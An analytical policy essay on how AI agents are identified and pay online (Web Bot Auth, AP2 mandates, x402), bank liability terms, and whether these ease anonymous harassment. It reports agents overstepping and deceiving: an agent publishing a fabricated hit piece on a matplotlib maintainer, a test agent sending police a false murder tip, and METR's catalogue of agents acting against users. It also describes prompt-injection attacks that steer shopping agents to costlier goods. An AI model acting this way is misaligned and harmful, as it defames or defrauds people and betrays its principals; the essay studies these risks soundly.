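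Rijo goes too far in concluding that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. The court decided only whether Amazon was likely to win on one kind of claim. Lifting the order against Perplexity doesn't oblige Amazon to serve Perplexity's agent, which Amazon can still try to detect and block. But the ruling makes it harder to use hacking law to force an operator to label its agent, so for now sites will have to rely mostly on technical barriers and incentives.

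### Honest agents sign and harmful ones pose as people

Voluntary identification may mostly cover the agents that pose the least risk to a site. An honest operator has good reason to sign its agent's requests, while someone planning fraud can leave their agent unsigned and have it imitate a person.

An older web certification scheme had the opposite problem. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, studied the seals that websites displayed to show they were trustworthy. A seal is useful only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one:

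P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

The best-known seal, TRUSTe, failed this test. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* found that, in a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of those with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it. Bad sites had more to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe checked them only lightly. It had reportedly revoked just two certifications in ten years. The seal from BBBOnline, a competitor with somewhat stricter rules, did carry some useful information. Edelman measured trustworthiness with data from SiteAdvisor, whose advisory board he sat on, but its automated tests for spam and harmful downloads were independent of the seals.

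Agent signatures could run into both problems. Harmful operators will stay out while a signature brings few benefits, but they will have a reason to enrol if sites give signed agents easier access. Web Bot Auth requires only a web address to enrol. Sites should therefore give privileges to operators with a good record rather than to everyone with a valid signature.

Adler and colleagues respond to the first problem by arguing that if trustworthy users can easily vouch for their agents, most will, and an agent without a credential will start to look suspicious. Sites can then treat unidentified agents more strictly. Economists call this process unraveling, because each honest party that discloses makes the remaining parties look worse for staying silent.

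But people don't sign their requests either. Meunier and Major state that a site can't infer anything about the sender from a missing signature, including whether it is a person. In the earlier example of a million sessions, 1,000 came from malicious agents, 200,000 from honest ones and 799,000 from people. Even if 90% of the honest agents signed and none of the malicious ones did, only 0.12% of the unsigned sessions would be malicious, barely more than the 0.10% of all sessions. Treating every unsigned visitor harshly would mostly punish people.

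Signatures are more useful when a site can also detect automated behaviour. The table uses the same detector as before, which flags 95% of agents and 1% of people, and assumes that no malicious agent signs.

| Honest agents that sign | Unsigned sessions flagged as automated | Share of these that are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| None | 198,940 | 0.5% |
| 2.3%, as in the Arkose data | 194,570 | 0.5% |
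| 90% | 27,940 | 3.4% |
| All | 8,940 | 10.6% |

The reply is sound in principle, but it needs far more agents to sign than do today. Even with full adoption, nearly nine in ten flagged visitors would be people the detector mistook for agents, so an extra check would make more sense than a ban. The calculation is also optimistic for the site, because a malicious operator can train or adjust an agent to behave more like a person.

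Some harmful users will send signed traffic without trying to hide. If someone tells a popular commercial assistant to harass a neighbour, the assistant's requests will carry the company's genuine signature. The site's operators may notice nothing wrong, but the neighbour will at least know which company to ask for records.

### What identification costs in privacy

A scheme that makes agents traceable can also make their users traceable. South and colleagues warn that a login provider in the middle of every transaction could see which services each agent visits and build a detailed profile of its user. Chan and colleagues note that hackers could steal the database that connects agent IDs to user accounts, or an overreaching government could demand it. A long-running personal assistant might leave logs of its user's health worries, political interests and purchases under one ID.

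Web Bot Auth poses less privacy risk to customers of a large AI company than to people who run their own agents, because thousands of customers share the company's signature. The draft forbids keys tied to an individual, but an agent that one person runs from a personal domain would still show every site the same address, which might contain the owner's name.

Personhood credentials avoid much of this tracking by design, but Adler and colleagues worry that people may speak less freely if they don't trust the technology, and that readers may dismiss anyone who chooses not to use it. A hostile government could also silence critics by refusing them credentials. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* similarly warns that binding agents to legal identities could discourage whistleblowers and expose people to doxxing, the publication of their private details.

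This privacy prevents victims from suing an abusive holder of a personhood credential whom they know only by a pseudonym, though a site can still ban the holder. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests a compromise in which a trusted intermediary keeps the user's identity and reveals it only when necessary, as internet providers sometimes do in criminal investigations. It leaves open who should be able to request the identity and on what grounds. Allowing only police requests would make harassment victims depend on the police taking their case, but if anyone could make a request, a harasser could use the same procedure to find a victim.

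## Payment systems built for AI agents

An agent that has proved who runs it still needs a way to pay. Mythos 5 could open free accounts, but it never got the small sum it needed for a phone number. Since 2025, card networks, AI companies and cryptocurrency firms have built systems that let agents spend money. The card-based systems tie an agent to a customer a bank has already identified, but a stablecoin payment can go through without anyone identifying the customer.

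### Who answers for a card payment

With an ordinary payment card, the cardholder's bank, called the issuer, identifies the cardholder before issuing the card. The merchant also has to register with a bank or payment processor. When the cardholder buys something, the processor sends the card details over a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the issuer, which approves or declines the payment. The issuer knows whose card it is even if the merchant never checks a name.

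A cardholder who didn't make a purchase, or never received it, can dispute the charge. The issuer can then reverse the payment, and the merchant can contest the reversal with evidence such as a delivery record. The outcome often depends on whether the cardholder authorised the payment.

AI agents make it harder to decide who is responsible for a mistaken purchase. A user who tells an agent to buy running shoes has authorised a purchase, but perhaps not the specific pair the agent chooses. The documentation for AP2, a payment protocol from Google, lists the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and the payment network among those who might be responsible for a mistake.

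### One pair of shoes on the card networks

Mastercard Agent Pay lets AI agents pay for online purchases on a user's behalf. According to Mastercard's *The Rails for Agentic Commerce*, only agents that have registered and passed a security review can use the network. The user logs in to the agent's platform and authorises the payment. The platform then obtains a payment token, a substitute for the card number that works once or within set limits. The agent submits the token at the checkout, and the shop's processor exchanges it for the real card details and sends the payment through the usual network.

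The agent never sees the card number, so a thief who breaks into it gets only a token of limited use. The issuer can see that a certified agent started the payment. Mastercard also wants agents to pass on intent data, such as what the user asked for and how much they would spend. In March 2026, Mastercard and Google released Verifiable Intent, which links the user's identity, the instructions and the result of the purchase, while showing each party only what it needs. But Mastercard describes the exchange of intent data between agents and merchants as a future feature. Until then, a shop may receive a valid token without learning that the order differs from what the user asked for, such as a different size.

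Before the agent can use its token, it has to get past the shop's bot defences. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare, is meant to help with this. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), it builds on the Web Bot Auth signatures and adds a statement of whether the agent is browsing or trying to pay. A shop can therefore let an agent look at shoes freely and apply stricter fraud checks when it tries to buy them.

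The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, handles the order. It first supported Instant Checkout, which OpenAI launched in September 2025 to let US users buy products inside ChatGPT. The shop remained the seller and was responsible for delivery and returns. OpenAI dropped Instant Checkout in March 2026. The protocol now mostly supplies ChatGPT with product information, and users pay on the shop's website or app. In the shoe example, a person who can see the price makes an ordinary card payment.

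Stripe, Visa, Mastercard and American Express each have their own way to give an AI agent a limited payment credential, and AAIF says that no open standard works across all the networks.

### Shoes for up to $120

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to prove what the user approved, using records called mandates. Google published the first version in 2025 and a second in April 2026, which added support for purchases made while the user is away. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version step by step.

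Suppose the user is willing to pay up to $120 and stays at the screen. The agent finds a pair for $112, including delivery.

1. The shop signs the checkout, which fixes the shoes and the price.
2. The agent drafts two mandates. The Checkout Mandate is for the shop, and the Payment Mandate is for the companies that handle the money.
3. A "trusted surface", which is a screen that no AI model controls, shows the user the details. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and both mandates are signed electronically.
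4. The credential provider, such as the company behind a digital wallet, checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase.
5. The shop compares the Checkout Mandate with the checkout it signed, and its processor takes the payment. The agent gets a receipt for the order and another for the payment.

A hash connects the records. It is a short string that a program calculates from a document, and changing even one character of the document gives a different string. The two mandates must satisfy:

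hash in Checkout Mandate = hash in Payment Mandate = H(signed checkout)

If somebody changed the price to $212 after the user approved it, the hashes would no longer match and the payment should fail.

None of these records contains the $120 limit. While the user is present, the limit is only an instruction to the agent, and the user enforces it by reading the price. If the agent offered a $130 pair and the user approved it without checking the price, the mandates would still be valid.

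AP2 also lets a trusted company that provides the agent hold the signing key, so the signature may not come from the user's own key. In that case, the mandate shows that the company recorded an approval, and the shop and the credential provider have to trust that the record is accurate.

AP2 sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, the payment networks and the processor, and sends the Checkout Mandate, which lists the goods, to the shop. So the bank can see a $112 payment to a shoe shop, perhaps with a note that an agent took part, but it may not know which shoes the user approved. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that speakers at a banking conference in November discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated.

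### When the user is away

Now suppose the shoes cost $140 and the user wants the agent to buy them if the price falls to $120 or less. The agent first states how it has interpreted the request. The user confirms this and approves two *open* mandates, which contain conditions instead of a finished order. According to Eco, a payments vendor, the conditions can include permitted shops and items, a budget and a range of dates. The mandates also contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.

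A week later, the price drops to $112. The shop signs the checkout as before, but the agent now completes the mandates and signs them with its own private key. The shop and the credential provider check that this key matches the one the user approved and that the purchase meets the conditions. They should reject a $135 pair even if the agent has signed for it.

| Record | User present | User away | Who checks it |
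|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout: these shoes, $112 | The shop signs | The shop signs | The user, if present; the shop, when the mandate comes back |
| Open mandates: shoes, up to $120 | None | The user, or the agent's provider after the user approves | The shop and the credential provider |
| Final Checkout Mandate | The user, or the agent's provider after the user approves | The agent | The shop |
| Final Payment Mandate | The user, or the agent's provider after the user approves | The agent | The credential provider and the processor |

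The $120 limit is much more useful here because companies other than the agent's own can enforce it, but they can enforce only the terms written in the mandate. If the user forgot to specify a size, a children's pair at $119 would pass. A shop that can't tell what the user wants may require the user to come back and choose. The first version of the AP2 documentation gives the example of a concert with three kinds of seat that all fit the user's request.

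An agent might also try to buy the shoes from two shops at once and end up with both pairs. AP2 forbids an agent from creating overlapping mandates until it has a receipt showing that the earlier attempt failed. That rule depends on the agent following it, and neither shop can see the other's order. The credential provider is better placed to catch the second payment because it receives both requests for a token.

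Mandates are also evidence in a dispute. Suppose the user asked for red shoes and the agent chose blue ones. If the user approved the final order, the mandate shows that they agreed to blue shoes, which supports the shop's case. If the user was away and the open mandate specified red, comparing it with the order shows that the agent broke its instructions. The 2025 documentation describes several cases like this but leaves each payment network to decide who bears the loss.

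### Paying two cents over x402

The x402 protocol takes its name from a code that web engineers reserved in the 1990s for "Payment Required". Hardly anyone used the code, because the fixed fees on card payments made very small sales unprofitable. Cloudflare and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase revived the idea in May 2025, and the Linux Foundation now looks after the protocol, according to Visa.

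Suppose an agent needs one page from a database that charges two cents a page. It requests the page, and the server replies with code 402, the price, and the wallet address to pay. The agent signs a two-cent stablecoin transfer and repeats the request with the transfer attached. The server, or a payment processor working for it, checks the signature and has the transfer recorded on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The server then delivers the page.

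The agent didn't open an account with the database, so there was no sign-up form to put a CAPTCHA or phone check on. It didn't need a card either. A stablecoin wallet is basically a pair of cryptographic keys, which any program can generate for free.

Companies can still identify users or block payments at several points. A regulated exchange has to identify customers who buy coins with ordinary money or cash them out. The payment processor may know who the seller is and may refuse payments from certain wallets. The companies that issue the largest stablecoins can freeze coins at a particular address without knowing the owner's name.

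Between those points, the payment may involve no named person. The database receives a wallet address, and the agent may have earned its coins from another agent. The ledger keeps a permanent record of the transfer, so investigators can follow the coins from wallet to wallet, but they learn a name only if the trail reaches a company or person who knows one.

A stablecoin payment also lacks the card system's dispute process. If the database takes the two cents and sends a blank page, the agent depends on the seller for a refund. Freezing the seller's coins would prevent the seller from transferring them but wouldn't return the money.

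### Other rails and accounts for agents

Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo launched the Machine Payments Protocol in March 2026, with contributions from Visa. Servers using it also answer with code 402, but the agent can pay by card, digital wallet or stablecoin. The protocol supports payment sessions for services an agent uses continuously, such as rented computing power. How much anyone knows about the payer depends on the payment method.

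Ant International, a payments company based in Singapore, offers businesses an account that an agent can use under set permissions. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that Ant checks the agent's identity, monitors what it does in real time and lets the business intervene. Despite the headline, the account holder is the business, so Ant can turn to the company behind the agent. Agents can pay each other as little as a millionth of a dollar.

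The table compares the systems. Some entries are inferences from how each system works, especially about who could cut an agent off.

| System | Who was identified | Who can revoke access | Spending limits | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary card | Cardholder and merchant | Cardholder or issuer | Credit limit or balance | Bank and merchant records |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Cardholder, merchant and registered agent | Cardholder, issuer or Mastercard | Limits on the token | Card records that show an agent took part |
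| Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent, through its signature | The shop, or Visa for agents on its list | None of its own | Signed web requests |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Merchant; payer at the shop's checkout | Depends on the payment method | Depends on the payment method | The shop's order records |
| AP2 | The holder of the payment method; the agent's key if the user is away | Credential provider, by refusing a token; open mandates also expire | The approved price, or the limits in the open mandate | Mandates and receipts |
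| x402 | Possibly nobody | Whoever controls the wallet, before payment; the stablecoin's issuer, by a freeze | Wallet balance, and any limits in the wallet software | Public transfers between wallet addresses |
| Machine Payments Protocol | Depends on the payment method | Depends on the payment method | Session budget or limits on the token | Card records or public transfers |
| Ant's agent account | The business and the agent | The business or Ant | Permissions that the business sets | Account records |

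### How much agents are buying

Agents have made real purchases on the card networks, but the companies have published little about how many. In March 2026, an agent bought a book with a Visa credential, and Banco Santander called it Europe's first live end-to-end payment by an agent. Callsign (2026), a company that sells fraud controls to banks, says this was not a demonstration, because the card, the merchant and the payment were all real. The purchase shows that the system works, but because a bank arranged it, it is very little evidence of demand.

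Visa announced in July that agents were completing purchases at real shops across Europe. Mastercard reports live agent transactions in several markets, including Thailand and Latin America. Neither report includes transaction volumes. OpenAI dropped Instant Checkout, which suggests that even a company with a huge audience found it hard to move checkout into a chat. In a study published in August, Aviv and colleagues could not find a complete public deployment of AP2.

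Stablecoin payments are easier to count because the ledger is public. Visa and the data company Artemis studied activity up to 21 April 2026.

| Protocol | Period | Payments | Total value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x402 | From May 2025 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | $0.14 |
| Machine Payments Protocol | From mid-March 2026 | about 115,000 | about $25,000 | $0.22 |

These figures leave out activity that the researchers identified as tests or wash trading, in which someone pays themselves to make a system look busy. Some artificial traffic probably remains undetected. The ledger also doesn't show whether an AI model or an ordinary script initiated a payment, so 109.6 million is better read as a count of automated payments than of purchases by agents.

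The averages in the last column are value divided by number of payments. They don't match Visa's statement that the average payment on both protocols is a fraction of a cent. Perhaps Visa meant a typical payment, since a few larger ones could pull the average up to 14 or 22 cents. Either way, the payments are too small for a card with a fixed fee.

The number of payments is large, but their total value is small. A busy supermarket can take in $15 million in a year. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) notes that Google's AP2, Cloudflare, Stripe and Amazon's cloud business have built in support for x402. This makes x402 easier for developers to adopt, but it doesn't show that these companies' customers use it. The April figures are also old for such a young market, and the current volume may be very different.

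### Authorised agents that buy the wrong thing

A shopping agent can make a bad purchase without anyone stealing a card or forging a signature. The agent reads product pages, reviews and messages from sellers, and some of that text may be written to manipulate it, an attack security researchers call prompt injection. Any mandate the agent signs after being manipulated this way will still be genuine.

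*Whispers of Wealth* (2026), which tested an agent built on the first version of AP2, explains that mandates protect the execution of a payment but not the reasoning that led to it. Aviv and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the second version. They catalogued 48 threats, rated eight of them high in at least one type of system, and demonstrated all eight on their own test system. The catalogue is useful to developers, but it doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed against a commercial service with its own defences.

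In *AgentLAB* (2026), shopping agents picked nearly the cheapest suitable product when nobody interfered. With the same instructions, they chose products that cost two to three times as much after persuasive text was planted in search results and on product pages. One agent that had seen a suitable shirt for $13.71 bought one for $49.99. If the user had signed an open mandate for a shirt costing up to $60, that purchase would have passed every check.

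The user may never notice such an attack. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark of these attacks, scores deception separately from disruption of the task, so an agent that buys the product promoted in a fake review can count as deceived and still have completed its task. The bank would also record a successful payment, and the customer would receive a product.

Limits help because they cap the damage. If an open mandate allows n purchases of up to L dollars each, then:

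largest possible loss = n × L

That is $120 for one pair of shoes. It is $1,440 a year for a monthly order with the same limit, unless the mandate also sets a lower total budget. Tight limits on the price and the shop are therefore more useful than a long description of the user's taste, but they also make the agent more likely to find nothing to buy.

Mastercard suggests that merchants could use intent data to spot an agent that someone has tricked. Merchants might catch a very unusual order, but one that planted the misleading text has no reason to report it, and even an honest one may not object to selling the expensive shirt. The issuer has a better incentive to compare the order with the instructions, but it can do so only if it receives both.

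Some weaknesses are in the payment process rather than the model. AAIF cites research from July 2026 that found 33 vulnerabilities in the protocols of three commerce platforms for agents. Weak checks in the payment process allowed the attacks the researchers demonstrated, whichever model the agent used. Earlier studies of AP2 had found that someone could reuse a mandate, and Google added defences against this in the second version.

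Researchers have found problems in x402 as well. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) concludes that the protocol is "not yet fully secure by construction". *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* tests it against five requirements, including that the payment matches the price, that it counts only for the intended request, and that nobody can use the same authorisation twice. When such a check fails, the seller may well deliver something without getting paid. One theft hardly matters at two cents a page, but a program could repeat it thousands of times.

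### Who bears the loss

Banks have started to cover AI agents' requests in their terms. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* tells customers that requests from an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you" under terms that took effect on 24 November 2026. If a fake review led an agent to spend $120 from a user's Wells Fargo account on useless shoes, the bank could treat the request as the user's own.

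*Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the full agreement as saying that an agent's transactions "are deemed" to have the customer's authorisation, without further checks by the bank. The bank says it doesn't monitor or review what agents do, even when somebody has manipulated the information they act on. A customer who withdraws an agent's permission must keep proof of the withdrawal, and stays responsible for the agent until the bank has been told. The agreement defines an agent broadly enough to include a simple bookkeeping script.

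*씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) reports that Citi now holds customers responsible even if someone hacks their agent, and that JPMorgan, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens have also changed their terms. Since Citi already bars outside agents from logging in, the new clause will matter most to customers whose agents get in anyway.

The banks have a reasonable argument, since they didn't choose the agent, can't inspect it and may not know what the customer told it to do. But they also have a commercial interest in keeping agents out. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, points out that several of the banks are building their own AI assistants.

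These terms can't override the law. Wells Fargo's terms apply "subject to applicable law", and US rules often limit a consumer's liability for an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if the consumer reports it promptly. The statute behind those rules forbids contracts that waive consumers' rights under it. Business accounts don't have this protection, so the new terms may matter most to small companies that let an agent pay their bills.

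The $50 limit may not apply when a consumer's agent made the payment, according to the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks. If a consumer gives someone their card or login, the law generally treats that person's payments as authorised until the consumer tells the bank otherwise. The rule makes sense for a relative who borrows a card, but a court would have to decide whether it also covers software, and whether permission to buy shoes includes shoes that a fraudster chose. If the shoes arrive, the bank could also argue that the customer benefited from the payment, which would weaken a claim that it was unauthorised.

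Some payment companies have promised to cover these losses. American Express protects eligible cardholders against mistakes by registered agents. Ant says it will cover 100% of losses when an agent misreads an instruction or falls for a malicious prompt. The same $120 mistake could therefore cost a Wells Fargo customer the full amount and one of Ant's business customers nothing. American Express and Ant probably offer this protection partly because they decide which agents may use their systems and can refuse the riskiest ones. Wells Fargo has reserved the right to require customers to register their agents, which would give it some of the same control.

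Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account and is restricting agents while it works out who is liable. Requiring approval could prevent many of the mistakes described above, but it would make an agent much less useful for buying something when the price drops while the user is asleep.

Regulators have only begun to address the problem. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that federal banking agencies had left AI agents out of their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to cover them. In November, officials in different parts of the world asked how a bank can tell whether an agent has authority to move a customer's money, according to *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026).

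PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators were examining whether banks were unfairly holding customers liable under the new terms. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was looking into the terms of major banks. If regulators make the banks pay for agents' mistakes, customers will be better protected, but the banks will have another reason to block agents they haven't approved.

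## Whether agent identity and payment systems make anonymous targeting easier

The disputes over banks' terms concern customers who lose money through their own agents. Those terms don't protect anyone a customer uses an agent to target. If a customer buys a service through an agent to harass a neighbour, every mandate, token and spending limit can work as designed without protecting the neighbour.

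Targeting here means singling out one person to frighten, harass or discredit them. The target may not know who is behind it, and sometimes investigators can't find out either, even with a court order. When someone pays by card, the police can identify the payer but the target can't. The new agent identity and payment systems mostly affect what investigators can find out, because they show the target very little.

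### Easier, harder or much the same

The new systems could make anonymous targeting easier for three reasons: sites that used to block all software must now let some in, a program can pay over x402 without opening an account, and a harmful agent can go undetected among legitimate ones.

The claim about sites is still mostly a prediction. The self-described agent that wrote to Schneier said it was an AI in the first line of everything it posted, and complained that sites refused it just as they refuse undeclared software. A second self-described agent examined the sign-up rules of 477 sites on Lemmy, a network of independently run forums. It found that 257 required a written application, and eight of those included an instruction in the form to catch language models. Schneier allows that people may have written both emails. But several large banks were also refusing agents in October, so there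 is little sign that sites in general are opening to them.

The large number of honest agents does less to hide someone pursuing a single target than to hide thieves from a bank, because a person who sent a few messages from their own home already looked like an ordinary user in 2023. The remaining change is that x402's design lets buyers pay without an account. This makes anonymous targeting easier only if the seller accepts stablecoins and nobody can connect the buyer's wallet to a name.

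Signed agents, spending limits and payment tokens could make targeting harder, because they add a trail and a way to cut the agent off. Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Web’s Rules of Engagement* compares an unsigned bot to someone in a costume shouting that they are a police officer, and a signed one to an officer with a badge that others can check. The comparison is fair, but a harasser can simply use an unsigned agent. The trail will mostly help catch careless people who use whatever assistant is on their phone. There may be many of them, but nobody has measured how many.

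A third view is that the new systems hardly matter, because contacting or defaming someone never required identification and the real barrier was labour. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) supports the point about labour, at least for cyberattacks. It describes attackers who work faster and attack more widely and deeply with fewer resources. A rough formula for the cost of targeting one person is:

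cost = n × a + h × w + m

Here n is the number of accounts, a the price of each, h the hours of work, w the value of an hour and m the bill for using an AI model. Suppose the harasser needs three accounts at $0.29 each, the earlier estimate for an American phone check, and ten hours of research and writing worth $15 an hour. The total is $150.87, including 87 cents for the accounts. If an agent cuts the work to one hour and uses $5 of computing, the total falls to $20.87. Each account would then have to cost about $44, or 150 times as much, to bring the total back to $150.87.

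Only the account price in this example comes from data, and someone with a grudge may not put a price on their own time. But people get tired, lose interest and have second thoughts during ten hours of work. The third view is probably right that sign-up checks and agent signatures make little difference, but that doesn't mean targeting is no easier than it was in 2023.

### The article about a matplotlib maintainer

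Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. His *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of four posts from February 2026, is the most detailed account of an agent targeting one person outside a test.

An agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib's code. The project requires every code submission to involve a person who understands the code, so Shambaugh closed the proposal. The agent then went through Shambaugh's past contributions, searched the internet for personal information and published a 1,100-word article. In it, the agent accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as facts.

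The agent needed very few accounts to do this. It submitted the code, posted comments and published its blog through GitHub. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that anyone can install on their own computer without registering. The agent's operator said it had also spent time on Moltbook, a social network for agents, which required only an unverified account on X. Nothing in Shambaugh's description of the incident suggests that any of these services required an identity document.

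The agent identified itself as an OpenClaw agent, so Shambaugh knew that an AI agent had written the article but not who was responsible for it. A rule that only required agents to label themselves would not have helped him find out.

The operator came forward anonymously after six days. They called the project a social experiment and told Shambaugh that they had neither ordered the article nor read it before publication. They had mostly sent the agent messages of five to ten words, including an instruction to respond to comments without asking. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. When the series ended, the operator's name was still not public.

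It is also uncertain how much the agent did by itself. Shambaugh, the target of the attack, estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that its operator directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. An activity record that Shambaugh compiled with a reader's help shows that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and that the article appeared eight hours in. This is good evidence that software did the work, though a person could still have ordered it.

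The platforms did little. GitHub does not appear to have intervened during the six days, and the agent kept proposing changes to other projects. Particle News' *Matplotlib maintainers rebuff AI agent, lock discussion after bot’s public attack*, an aggregator's summary, reports that the maintainers restricted the discussion to project members and restated their rule, and that the agent's article later came down. Shambaugh, however, wrote that the article stayed up after the agent apologised. He eventually asked the operator to shut the agent down and GitHub to preserve the account as a public record, after which the account went quiet.

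About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, usually where somebody had linked directly to its blog. This shows that the article persuaded some readers, although the comments weren't a representative sample. Shambaugh was also better prepared than most people would have been, because they already knew how such agents worked, had removed their details from data brokers' sites, and had several hours free that day to write a reply.

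Newer identity and payment systems would probably not have changed the outcome. The operator ran the agent on a virtual machine under their own control, so no AI company could sign its requests. The agent didn't need to buy anything to publish the article. The operator had probably paid for access to at least one AI model, and a billing record might have been an investigator's best lead. But they switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

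Nobody seems to know how common such attacks are. In November, nine months later, the researcher J. Nathan Matias was still asking publicly whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment and intimidation, and he linked to Shambaugh's first post as his example (Matias, 2026).

### Five tasks, before and after

A second incident shows that an agent may need only a public web form to contact someone. *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (bdnews24, 2026), citing the BBC, reports that an Anthropic test agent used one to send an invented murder tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July. A spam filter caught the tip. Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September and told the police on 7 October, so tracing the agent took more than two months even though the company was running it.

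The table compares the usual controls in 2023 and 2026. Practices vary between sites, so it describes typical cases.

| Task | Control and trail in 2023 | Control and trail in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | None for open pages; website logs | Much the same, with more blocking of bots; the AI company may also have a log | The matplotlib incident |
| Making contact | CAPTCHA or phone code for an account, and often nothing for a web form; account and network records | The same; a signature if the agent's operator chooses to add one | The police tip; protocol design for signatures |
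| Publishing | Email address and CAPTCHA; account and hosting records | The same | The matplotlib incident |
| Buying a service | Usually a card; bank and merchant records | A card token with limits, or a stablecoin payment without an account; card records or transfers between wallets | Protocol design |
| Hiring a person | Usually a marketplace account and a card; messages, payment and the worker's memory | The same on older sites; newer ones let software hire and may accept stablecoins | Public listings; use for targeting is conjecture |

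The first three tasks are enough to damage someone's reputation, and the new systems barely affect them. A site can require a signature before it lets an agent post, but a harasser can have the agent write the text and then post it by hand.

Buying and hiring have changed more. Account-free payments weaken the payment trail, while card tokens strengthen it, so the overall effect depends on how the buyer pays. No incident described here involves an agent buying a service or hiring someone to target an individual.

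### Who is behind the agent

The next table gives the likely effect of the new systems on each task, compared with 2023. It leaves out the fall in labour costs, which affects every row.

| Task | Person using an agent as a tool | Verified user's agent exceeding its instructions | Agent with no principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Almost no change | Easier to trace if the agent signs its requests | Slightly easier if it can pay for data |
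| Making contact | No change for a careful person | Easier to trace, but not easier to stop | Almost no change |
| Publishing | No change for a careful person | Easier to trace, but not easier to stop | Almost no change |
| Buying a service | Easier to hide only with a wallet that leads to no name | Harder, because of limits and tokens | Easier if it has money |
| Hiring a person | Easier to hide only with such a wallet | Harder if the site requires the user's approval | Easier if it has money |

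The new systems help most when a verified user's agent goes beyond what the user asked for, because the user has no reason to hide, the agent uses the credentials it was given, and the bank or AI company can revoke them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. METR adds cases as it finds them, so the list doesn't measure how often agents do this. Few spending controls would prevent a cruel message, because sending one costs nothing.

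If the operator's account is true, the matplotlib agent also exceeded its instructions. But no service is known to have verified the operator, so this case had none of the advantages of a verified user. A person can set up an agent, barely supervise it and remain as hard to find as someone who planned the attack.

A person who uses an agent to target someone can choose the least traceable method. Paying without an account may make them slightly more anonymous, unless the coins can be traced to an exchange that has identified the payer.

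An agent with no principal has the most to gain from payments that require no name, because it has none to give, but it still needs money. The agent that wrote to Schneier found a marketplace that accepted a newly created wallet without an identity check. The only job there that would have paid quickly enough required a stake of $13.27 for a chance at $10.50, and the agent had started with $4.75. It described the marketplace as "open at the identity layer, closed at the capital layer". An operator had given this agent its starting money, so its experience is only a rough guide to how an agent without an operator would fare.

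### Identification at hiring and pay-out

Hiring sites could ask customers to prove who they are, at least for jobs that involve visiting, calling or watching a particular person. The site would hold the customer's name without showing it to the worker. This check looks like the most useful of the identity checks, because it comes just before a stranger might turn up at somebody's door, and most customers don't order such jobs. It also fits the advice of Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) that identity requirements should be stricter for more consequential actions.

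Identity checks at pay-out show who received the money rather than who ordered the work. They could hinder an agent with no principal, but a site that wants to find the customer has to identify whoever puts money in.

Hadfield and colleagues also suggest that AI companies train their agents to refuse cryptocurrency payments unless a person has approved them. This would slow an agent that has strayed from its instructions, but a harasser would just approve the payment, and an open model's owner could train the refusal away. Hadfield and colleagues warn that blocking agents from ordinary payment systems may drive them to cryptocurrencies, which could make matters worse.

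### Logs, registers and unsigned agents

Lawmakers could require AI companies to keep records of what their agents do. The Philadelphia tip suggests that records alone are not enough, because Anthropic could eventually trace the agent but took 72 days to notice what it had done. Victims also need somewhere to report a message and someone obliged to search for the session that produced it. That search would be harder if the operator used several companies, as the matplotlib operator did, because each company would hold only part of the record.

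The search gets even harder when several agents share the work. Srinivasan (2026) argues that liability rules assume a single agent, and that policymakers should require traceability before courts have to improvise. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that agents can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish, so even deciding which AI caused a harm can be difficult. Neither log-keeping nor better labels would cover an open model running on a harasser's own computer. Shambaugh, who acknowledges that AI companies' own safeguards don't cover such models, wants operators to be traceable and liable, and platforms to have a duty to enforce the rules.

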